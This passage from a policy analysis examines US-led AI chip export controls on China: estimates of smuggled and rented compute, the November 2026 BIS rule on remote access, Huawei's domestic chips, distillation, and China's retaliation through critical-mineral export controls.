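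The draft treaty would spread these costs more evenly, since American and Chinese data centres would face the same limits as everyone else's. It would also let operators keep running existing models, which should preserve much of their business. Countries that stayed outside would fare much worse, because members would refuse them AI chips by default and would need permission to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. That technology dates from around 2011, so the rule would cover the main processors in most current phones and laptops. These restrictions would give hesitant countries a strong reason to join, but they would also punish people who have nothing to do with frontier AI and give their governments a reason to help anyone who could supply chips outside the agreement.

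## Smuggled chips, rented computing and home-grown substitutes

After four years of US chip controls, the best Chinese models are only about six months behind the best American ones. Yet the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying the ones US rules still allow and getting more out of the chips they have. No other country with a frontier AI industry has faced such controls, so all the evidence in this section comes from the US-led controls on China.

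### How much comes through each channel

All figures for chip smuggling and rented computing are estimates, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies rarely disclose what their customers rent. Many of these estimates come from organisations that want tighter controls.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank in that camp, but press accounts of them seem to conflict. Hindustan Times reported that renting supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) put renting at nearly a third and smuggled chips at 7 per cent.

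The rental figures differ because the lower one describes 2026 and the higher one is a forecast for the end of 2027 that assumed no new restrictions. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the institute's research, gives totals that fit both. China now rents the equivalent of 1 million H100s out of 4.6 million (22 per cent), and would have rented 2.8 million out of 8.8 million (32 per cent) by the end of 2027.

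The smuggling figures are less consistent. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 920,000, but 7 per cent of 8.8 million is only about 620,000, and China's stock of smuggled chips is unlikely to shrink by a third within a year. The 7 per cent refers to "advanced compute", which may exclude older chips. The institute may also have raised its estimate as more smuggling came to light, since the higher figure appeared about two weeks after the lower one. Until someone explains the gap, the share of smuggled chips is much less certain than the share of rented ones.

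Other estimates show how uncertain the figures are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known smuggling cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The Institute for Progress at first assumed that 276,000 would be smuggled in 2026, or 4 per cent of planned US production, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). An analyst's post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US computing power.

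| Estimate | Rented share of China's compute | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips acquired in 2024 | Not estimated | 10% for training (range 1–40%), 6% for running models (range 1–30%) |
| Institute for Progress in Hindustan Times, late 2026 | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| Institute for Progress in The Business Times, forecast for end of 2027 | Nearly a third | 7% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | A fifth of all compute, a third of what can train frontier models | No separate share |

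The last row comes from *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share at more than a third of all compute. It lowered the estimate because it built a new model, not because Chinese companies were renting less.

Even China's total computing power is a guess. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April, counted chips and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk then published a second estimate, based on demand, which also came to 2.8 million. It estimated that China's AI services and training needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that this was 20 per cent of the fleet, with the rest idle or in reserve at any moment. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the second estimate's plausible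 range for that share was 10 to 30 per cent, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

### Smuggling and the cases so far

Prosecutors generally describe middlemen who buy servers for a stated customer outside China and then ship them to China. Some defendants have pleaded guilty. In October 2025, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner admitted smuggling in a case involving a network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

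In the largest case, US prosecutors have indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. At about $31,000 a chip, the price used in the draft treaty's cost estimate for 16 H100s, that would be about 80,000 chips, more than half of CNAS's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Newer chips cost more, so the number would probably be lower. But if the charge is true, a few employees of one supplier diverted enough chips for a serious frontier laboratory.

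US prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Singapore has a separate case against five people and six companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that its latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected to crimes by their supplier. A conviction on that charge would not by itself show that any server reached China.

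Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the November scandal. The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed on 16 November that Commerce began investigating it in 2024 over possible chip diversion, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US and Singaporean officials inspected its premises.

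The suspicion rests mainly on large purchases and an apparent shortfall of chips. A Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology, a large amount for a little-known firm, and Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. It said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). The American investigation has continued since then. Malaysia is still checking whether the sister company re-exported anything, and the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says there is no evidence that it did. In November Megaspeed hired an American law firm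 to count its chips.

Enforcement seems to affect smuggling. In July 2025, after the US threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply, Malaysia began requiring permits to export or trans-ship advanced US chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, 80,000 Hours reports. Some of the lost trade may have moved to other countries, and some was presumably legal. Expansión cites a Financial Times report that black-market chip prices in China had doubled within a few months by mid-2026. This could mean that smugglers were finding it harder to get chips or that demand had risen.

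### Renting

Most rented computing for China is in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the tracked overseas compute with likely Chinese tenants. The main practical difficulty is moving data. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They used about 300 rented servers there.

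For years Washington could have restricted Chinese laboratories' use of rented chips but did not. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that BIS could already attach conditions on remote access to its export licences, and suggests reasons for holding back. Rented chips stay where American officials can learn something about their use, the rent goes to American cloud companies among others, and Washington can threaten to withdraw access it still allows. A Chinese laboratory that loses its lease can no longer use the chips, whereas it could keep using a smuggled chip for years.

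If the aim was to limit China's compute, the delay set it back considerably. From January to October 2026, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than half of the roughly 1.2 million that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in total.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that BIS announced on 16 November took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 18 January 2027. Under its main test, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know, or have reason to know, that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under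 a US arms embargo. Operators that link several sites into one pool must add up the sites' computing.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is about 760 chips, or 95 standard eight-chip servers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses nearly the same conversion, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s.

ChinaTalk calls this a very small cluster, and it is small compared with a frontier data centre. But at 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s could in about 115 days perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese company that was a data centre's only Chinese customer could therefore train a model with that much computing without anyone needing a licence. The limit suits a policy of delay, since DeepSeek-V3 is two years old. Under the draft treaty, which aims at a halt, inspectors would take an interest in as few as 16 chips.

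BIS relies on sellers to find out who a data centre's customers are. Sellers must obtain the data centre's own checks on those customers, and if it refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The rule still applies after the chips are delivered, so an operator that later takes on large Chinese customers needs a licence to do so. Using a middleman does not avoid the rule if the seller has reason to know that the middleman is training models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies.

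The separate licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries applies whatever the chips are for, and exporters who use the exemption for American buyers must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for companies that Washington has approved in advance. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules, and it may blacklist the companies involved.

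The data-centre test has an exception for software that only recommends products, services or content and generates nothing new. The exception could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, and ChinaTalk says that customer is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. BIS has to rely on reports about what the tenant is doing.

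Contract chipmakers come under the rule too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out checks that factories and packaging companies could use to show that a customer's chip was not a restricted AI processor. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show this. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to ByteDance, the search company Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects most phone chips to get approval eventually, however.

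How much the rule delays China depends mostly on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will set back China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its title would therefore require stopping about half. ChinaTalk is unsure whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, because Donald Trump has since pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating the chief executive who stepped down during the chip diversion scandal. The estimate also covers only the supply of chips, and Chinese models could be delayed less if their developers find other ways to catch up.

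### Rule, workaround, new rule

| Date | What Washington did | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips above set limits on speed and on data transfer between chips | Nvidia sold China redesigned chips just below the transfer limit |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and covered Chinese-owned companies in most of the world | Nvidia designed the weaker H20; Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad |
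| December 2024 to January 2025 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, added checks on contract chipmakers and announced worldwide licensing | Chinese companies had stockpiled memory, and renting continued |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the worldwide licensing system | Some sellers thought they could supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad |
| May 2026 | Issued guidance that such subsidiaries still needed licences | Companies that were not Chinese could buy the chips and rent them out |
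| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale renting outside the United States | Chinese companies can rent inside the United States, rent less than 12 million TPP or use the exception for recommendations |

Under the new rule, a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Virginia, because a sale to a data centre in the United States is not an export and BIS has little authority over it. ChinaTalk expects Washington to deal with this gap. A Beijing consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen might also lease computing in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, although the data-centre test applies there too.

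Sellers and Washington created several of the gaps that Chinese companies used. Nvidia designed chips to fit each limit. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department created the opening for overseas subsidiaries when it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) instead presents the May 2026 guidance as confirming a requirement that had applied since November 2023. If so, some sellers had been breaking the rule for a year because they thought it had lapsed.

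In November, BIS made a similar claim, that an older rule had always required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. It advised anyone who had read the rule differently to report themselves. The claim may frighten some operators into leaving the Chinese market.

### The chip Washington allows and Beijing discourages

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it will consider each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and moves data to and from memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers must show that American customers will not have to wait, and China can receive no more than half as many chips as the seller ships to US customers. An American laboratory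 must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone it lets use the chips remotely.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued in its announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Institute for Progress had already objected that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies could make.

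Very few H200s have gone to China. US officials called the number "trivial" in the summer, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026), which also reports that Beijing has ordered technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia. Hindustan Times describes the chip as effectively blocked, with many reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Yet Chinese companies want the chip. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to documents that a US House committee released in November. BIS returned the applications without a decision. This evidence supports the Treasury secretary's claim that Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers. Beijing seems to be reserving the Chinese market for domestic suppliers while its companies seek American chips for use abroad.

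Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in China this year. The cards are normally used for games and design, and fall just below the US limits.

### What Chinese factories can make

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing power equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, according to Epoch AI, so replacing all the rented computing power would take about 2.4 million Ascend 950s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, used two million as a "very aggressive" assumption for all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026.

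Even with that assumption, CFR calculated that Huawei would provide only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. Other estimates, made with different methods, are similarly low. Epoch AI expects less than 4 per cent this year, and David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for strict controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1 to 2 per cent. Huawei's largest sites are also far behind. Epoch AI found that its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

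Analysts disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in making processors. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, and CFR says it has been unable to get beyond the older 7-nanometre generation. In 2025 the consultancy SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about how many chips SMIC could make. Its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, when 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors each month.

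On that view, the bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. CXMT, China's main hope, has started making HBM3, but only a fifth of its output is usable. South Korean companies began shipping that generation in 2022. If CXMT solved that problem, Huawei's production could rise quickly, because SMIC would have processors to spare. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to grow, but not enough for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030.

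The research company TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for high-end AI chips to rise from 45 per cent in 2025 to nearly 90 per cent in 2026, with their shipments growing by 83 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). If those figures all count the same chips, the market as a whole would shrink. For every 100 chips buyers got in 2025, 45 Chinese and 55 foreign, they would get about 91 in 2026, 82 Chinese and 9 foreign. Most of the lost foreign chips were better than their Chinese replacements. The rise in domestic share would therefore reflect both growth in Chinese supply and the loss of foreign chips.

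Chinese chips are more useful for running AI models than for training them. Analysts quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, say that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many everyday tasks, but concede that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines. Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models that Chinese companies had developed by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

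### Needing fewer chips

Chinese laboratories, of which DeepSeek is the best-known example, have also become good at building efficient models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that limited compute and capital are among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on such models. But American developers can use the same techniques once Chinese laboratories publish them, so efficiency helps a target reach a given ability sooner without necessarily closing the gap.

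Distillation does more to close the gap. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this legitimately with their own models, and CNAS (2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extracting abilities on a large scale without permission. The method lets a laboratory benefit from an American company's computing without using an American chip, and export rules on chips don't stop it.

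The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between the two countries' models. 80,000 Hours explains that with a sixteenth of the computing, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, but they are only about six and a half months behind. A sixteenfold difference is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, closing half the gap is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. The arithmetic is sound, but skill, published research or uncounted computing may account for some of the reduction.

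Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, because it is a competitor and advocates tighter controls, and China denies that its developers distil maliciously. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House has accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of training its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from US laboratories. American laboratories have since cracked down on distillation, so Chinese developers are losing part of this help at the same time as their rented chips.

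### Do the controls backfire?

Nvidia and many Chinese commentators argue that the controls defeat their own purpose. They say that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei millions of customers who would never have chosen it, and gives China a reason to pay for a complete domestic supply chain. Once China has that supply chain, they argue, the United States will have nothing left to withhold. Defenders reply that China wanted independence anyway and that restrictions on machinery prevent it from succeeding.

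China's plans to make its own chips are older than the controls. In 2014 it set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan. The next year it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy whose planning documents set a target of meeting 70 per cent of the country's chip demand with domestic production by 2025. Progress was slow, and in 2021 factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made only about a sixth of the chips sold there.

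Spending rose afterwards, but it had already been rising. A second fund in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan, 47 per cent more than the first, and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion, 69 per cent more than the second. If the third fund had also grown by 47 per cent, it would have raised about 300 billion, so it exceeded the trend by roughly 15 per cent. This comparison is crude because the funds are only part of China's support for its chip industry. The trend may also reflect American pressure, since the United States had already acted against the telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019.

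The bigger change is in who buys Chinese chips. Before 2022 Chinese AI companies could ignore the government's ambitions and order from Nvidia. SCMP's *China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres* reported that in 2025 the government told publicly owned computing centres to get more than half of their chips from domestic suppliers. TrendForce relayed a Nikkei report that Shanghai wanted 70 per cent by 2027 and the city of Beijing wanted complete independence by the same year. A national programme to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years will use local suppliers for at least 80 per cent of its technology. Huawei's share of the Chinese market doubled between 2023 and 2025 to about a fifth. SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 per cent the day after BIS announced the November rule, while those of Chinese AI developers fell, which suggests that investors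 partly accept the backfire argument.

Licensing the H200 did not slow China's search for substitutes, so defenders of export controls can fairly say that China now pursues independence whether or not it can buy American chips. Critics of the controls can reply that the permission came too late, because a government that has seen four years of changing rules will prepare for another cut-off even while sales are legal. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, suggests that Beijing was also responding to Nvidia's chief executive, who had argued openly that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology.

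Both arguments can be right about different controls. A ban on finished chips creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on lithography machines and memory limits how many of those customers Huawei can serve. A coalition that restricted chips but kept selling the machines would give the target both a motive and the means to replace the chips. The United States came close to this in 2023 and 2024, when Chinese factories were buying nearly half of ASML's machines.

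So far, restrictions on machinery and memory have kept the supply of home-grown substitutes well below demand. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that state support was helping Chinese AI companies but that export controls still limited their computing power. It also found that shortages made the companies choose between better models now and less dependence later. The November rule has made that choice harder. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Alibaba expects to train more of its models on its own chips. Small laboratories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have fewer reserves and may suffer most.

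Forecasts of China's self-sufficiency in AI chips vary widely. The bank UBS thinks that domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors in 2028, while Morgan Stanley expects 70 per cent self-sufficiency only at the end of the decade. Huawei now says that its Ascend 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned. The Institute for Progress had expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Defenders of the controls therefore have less time than they thought on at least one measure, though an early launch is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei can make.

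If controls speed up China's self-sufficiency in chips, the harm depends on how long the restriction has to last. Suppose that China would have become self-sufficient in 2040 without controls and will now do so in 2035. A government that expects the decisive years of AI development to fall before 2030 loses nothing, since China still has fewer chips during those years. A coalition trying to enforce a halt for decades would lose five years of control over the supply, unless China had joined it and let inspectors into the new factories. The controls that best serve a short race could therefore leave a later halt with more chipmakers to monitor, built by a government that has already learned to make chips without the coalition's permission.

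## Retaliation through minerals and market access

China can stop exporting a mineral far faster than it can build its own chip industry, which will take years. It makes nearly all the world's gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and factories in the United States, Europe and Japan depend on both. It can also shut individual foreign companies out of its market. Evidence on this kind of retaliation comes from the chip controls and the tariff dispute alongside them, so nearly all of it concerns China.

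### Answering denial with denial

A target can retaliate by withholding something the restricting states need if it controls a chokepoint of its own. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain the source of this power. Money, data and goods travel through networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can use it to gather information on its rivals (the panopticon effect) or to cut them off (the chokepoint effect), provided its own laws and agencies let it direct the hub. The United States and its allies could do both through the bank messaging network SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could make American companies hand over data, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another country off.

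In minerals, China now meets much the same conditions that Farrell and Newman described in their study of American power. The refineries are on its territory, and it has been building a legal system for controlling exports. In December 2024 it combined its controls on dual-use exports into one expanded list, according to China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese politics and media. Its licences also require a commitment to a final use for each shipment, so officials learn which foreign factories depend on which material.

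China can retaliate with bans on mineral exports at little cost to its own sellers. The United States, for example, imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that losing Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, far more than the trade is worth but only about 0.01 per cent of national output.

The harm also falls mostly outside the AI industry. Nvidia's processors use silicon, whereas gallium goes mainly into specialised chips for radar, telecoms and power supplies, and rare earths go into electric motor magnets. Chinese restrictions would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers long before they slowed an American AI laboratory. Beijing is relying on those manufacturers to pressure their governments.

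The gallium figure below comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary. The graphite and antimony figures come from *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times. The rare-earth figures are International Energy Agency estimates reported in *Seltene Erden* (2026), an article on a German investor site.

| Material | China's share of world output |
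|---|---|
| Gallium (primary, low-purity) | 99% in 2025 |
| Germanium | Largest producer in 2025, with no official share; an industry group put it at about 60% in 2023 |
| Natural graphite | About 80% in 2025 |
| Antimony (mined) | 36% in 2025 |
| Rare earths for magnets, mined | About 60% in 2024 |
| Rare earths for magnets, refined | 91% in 2024 |
| Finished rare-earth magnets (sintered) | About 94% |

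China's share of rare earth production rises at each step from mine to magnet. American mines produced about 51,000 tons of rare earths in concentrate in 2025, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). But American factories made only about 300 tonnes of the strongest type of magnet that year, when the country needed roughly 48,000. China's dominance in minerals comes more from industry than from geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China led the world in producing 39 of 77 minerals in 2023, while its share of known reserves ranged only from 20 to 52 per cent.

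### Measures and countermeasures since 2023

| Measure | Issue | Chinese response | Delay | Whom it hit | Did either side withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Chips | Security review of the US memory maker Micron, 31 March 2023; partial ban on its products, 21 May | Nearly 6 months | Micron | No |
| Dutch rules on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | Chips | Licences for gallium and germanium, 3 July | 3 days | All foreign buyers | No |
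| Tighter US chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Chips | Licences for graphite, 20 October | 3 days | All foreign buyers | No |
| US controls on memory and equipment, 2 December 2024 | Chips | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US, 3 December; competition inquiry into Nvidia, 9 December | 1 day | US buyers, Nvidia | China paused the ban in November 2025; the US kept its controls |
| 10% US tariff, 4 February 2025 | Tariffs | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | Same day | All foreign buyers | China kept the licences under the truce; the US Supreme Court struck down the tariff in 2026 |
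| "Reciprocal" US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and restrictions on named US companies, 4 April | 2 days | All foreign buyers, US companies | The US cut the tariffs; China paused the company restrictions but kept the licences |
| US warning against using Huawei's AI chips, 13 May 2025 | Chips | Protest | None | Nobody | No |
| US affiliates rule, 29 September 2025 | Export controls in general | Worldwide rare-earth controls, 9 October | 10 days | All foreign buyers | Both paused |
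| Dutch intervention at Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Chips, in part | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, 4 October | 4 days | Carmakers in several countries | Both eased in November 2025 |
| US guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad, May 2026 | Chips | Protest, 4 June | None | Nobody | No |
| Measures by US telecoms and homeland security agencies, up to summer 2026 | Other | Stricter checks on drone exports, bans on dealing with seven US organisations, and an inquiry into printers, 5 August | Unclear | US drone buyers, named organisations | No |
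| US restrictions on foreign robots, July 2026 | Other | Licences for certain legged robots, 30 November | 4 months, if the two are linked | All foreign buyers | No |
| US rule on rented computing, 16 November 2026 | Chips | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November | None by early December | Nobody so far | China extended its pause on the minerals ban |

The affiliates rule drew the most far-reaching response. The United States' Entity List is a blacklist of foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply. Until September 2025, a blacklisted company could often buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which blacklisted ones together own at least half. Two blacklisted companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent would meet that threshold, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains.

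Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and said foreign factories would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the products' value. Officials would decide case by case on applications involving the most advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. The United States already claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule. Donald Trump responded by threatening a further 100 per cent tariff, and on 30 October he and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea.

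Under the truce, each government suspended its new measure for a year in exchange for the other doing the same, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) scheduled the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, so Washington would have to act to keep the truce.

In September 2026 the two sides extended the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS then extended the suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). On 9 November China announced a matching extension of the suspension of its rare-earth controls. It also continued to suspend its April 2025 measures against two groups of American companies, one of 16 and one of 11, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026). The April 2025 licences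 for seven rare earths have stayed in force throughout.

### Nexperia and other companies

Nexperia is a Dutch company, owned by China's Wingtech, that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. The US had blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, so the affiliates rule automatically covered Nexperia. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take control of the company's main decisions, and a court in Amsterdam soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. The minister said he feared losing technology to China and denied acting under American pressure. But court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would almost certainly have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption.

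China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks Honda had to cut production in North America. After the Busan truce China exempted orders for civilian use, and the Dutch minister suspended his own order on 19 November 2025. Deliveries remained unreliable because the Dutch headquarters and the Chinese plant were by then in open conflict.

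American companies have faced retaliation more directly. China's competition authority opened its inquiry into Nvidia because the company, when it won approval for a merger, had promised to keep supplying Chinese customers, and US export controls stopped it from doing so. WilmerHale's *China Imposes Series Of Measures To Counter US Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that on the day of the 2024 minerals ban, four Chinese industry associations told their members to be cautious about buying American chips.

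In August 2026 China banned all dealings with Compliance Testing, a US company it accused of helping the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, act against Chinese firms. The ban was part of a package of countermeasures that China's commerce ministry called "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

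Newer Chinese rules could make US controls harder to enforce. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports a US government warning that companies may now face penalties in China for complying with American sanctions and export controls. China's commerce ministry replied that companies which obey Chinese law have nothing to fear. But a chip seller with factories in China might be unable to obey both governments.

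### The round of November 2026

Before the November rule, the truce depended partly on an unwritten bargain. According to The Business Times, Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. US officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

BIS released its rule on rented computing on 16 November. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing could have retaliated just by letting the pause on its 2024 minerals ban expire as scheduled on 27 November.

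The US rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials until 27 January 2027. The extension also keeps stricter checks on graphite on hold. Ordinary licence requirements remain, as does a ban on sales to US military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

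On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The rate matched the level in the two countries' earlier agreement, but Washington warned that it could double the tariff if trade talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. China announced its robot controls on 30 November, a few hours before the United States warned companies about doing business in China.

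*China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called China's export controls tit-for-tat for US restrictions on robots in July. Xinhua's official account, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), mentions only national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation. Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, so Beijing may be adding them to the list of products it can withhold.

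On 1 December the commerce ministry included the rule on rented computing in a long list of complaints about US policy, published in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). It announced no countermeasure against the rule.

### Retaliation is not automatic

China took some action after six of the table's nine measures on chips or export controls, and after both tariff increases. The table overstates how often China retaliates, because it leaves out many smaller US steps, such as routine additions to the blacklist, that China answered only with a statement.

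The timing can also mislead, because some of these controls might have come eventually whatever Washington and its allies did. Three days is very little time to write a licensing system for gallium, so Beijing had presumably prepared it earlier and waited for an occasion.

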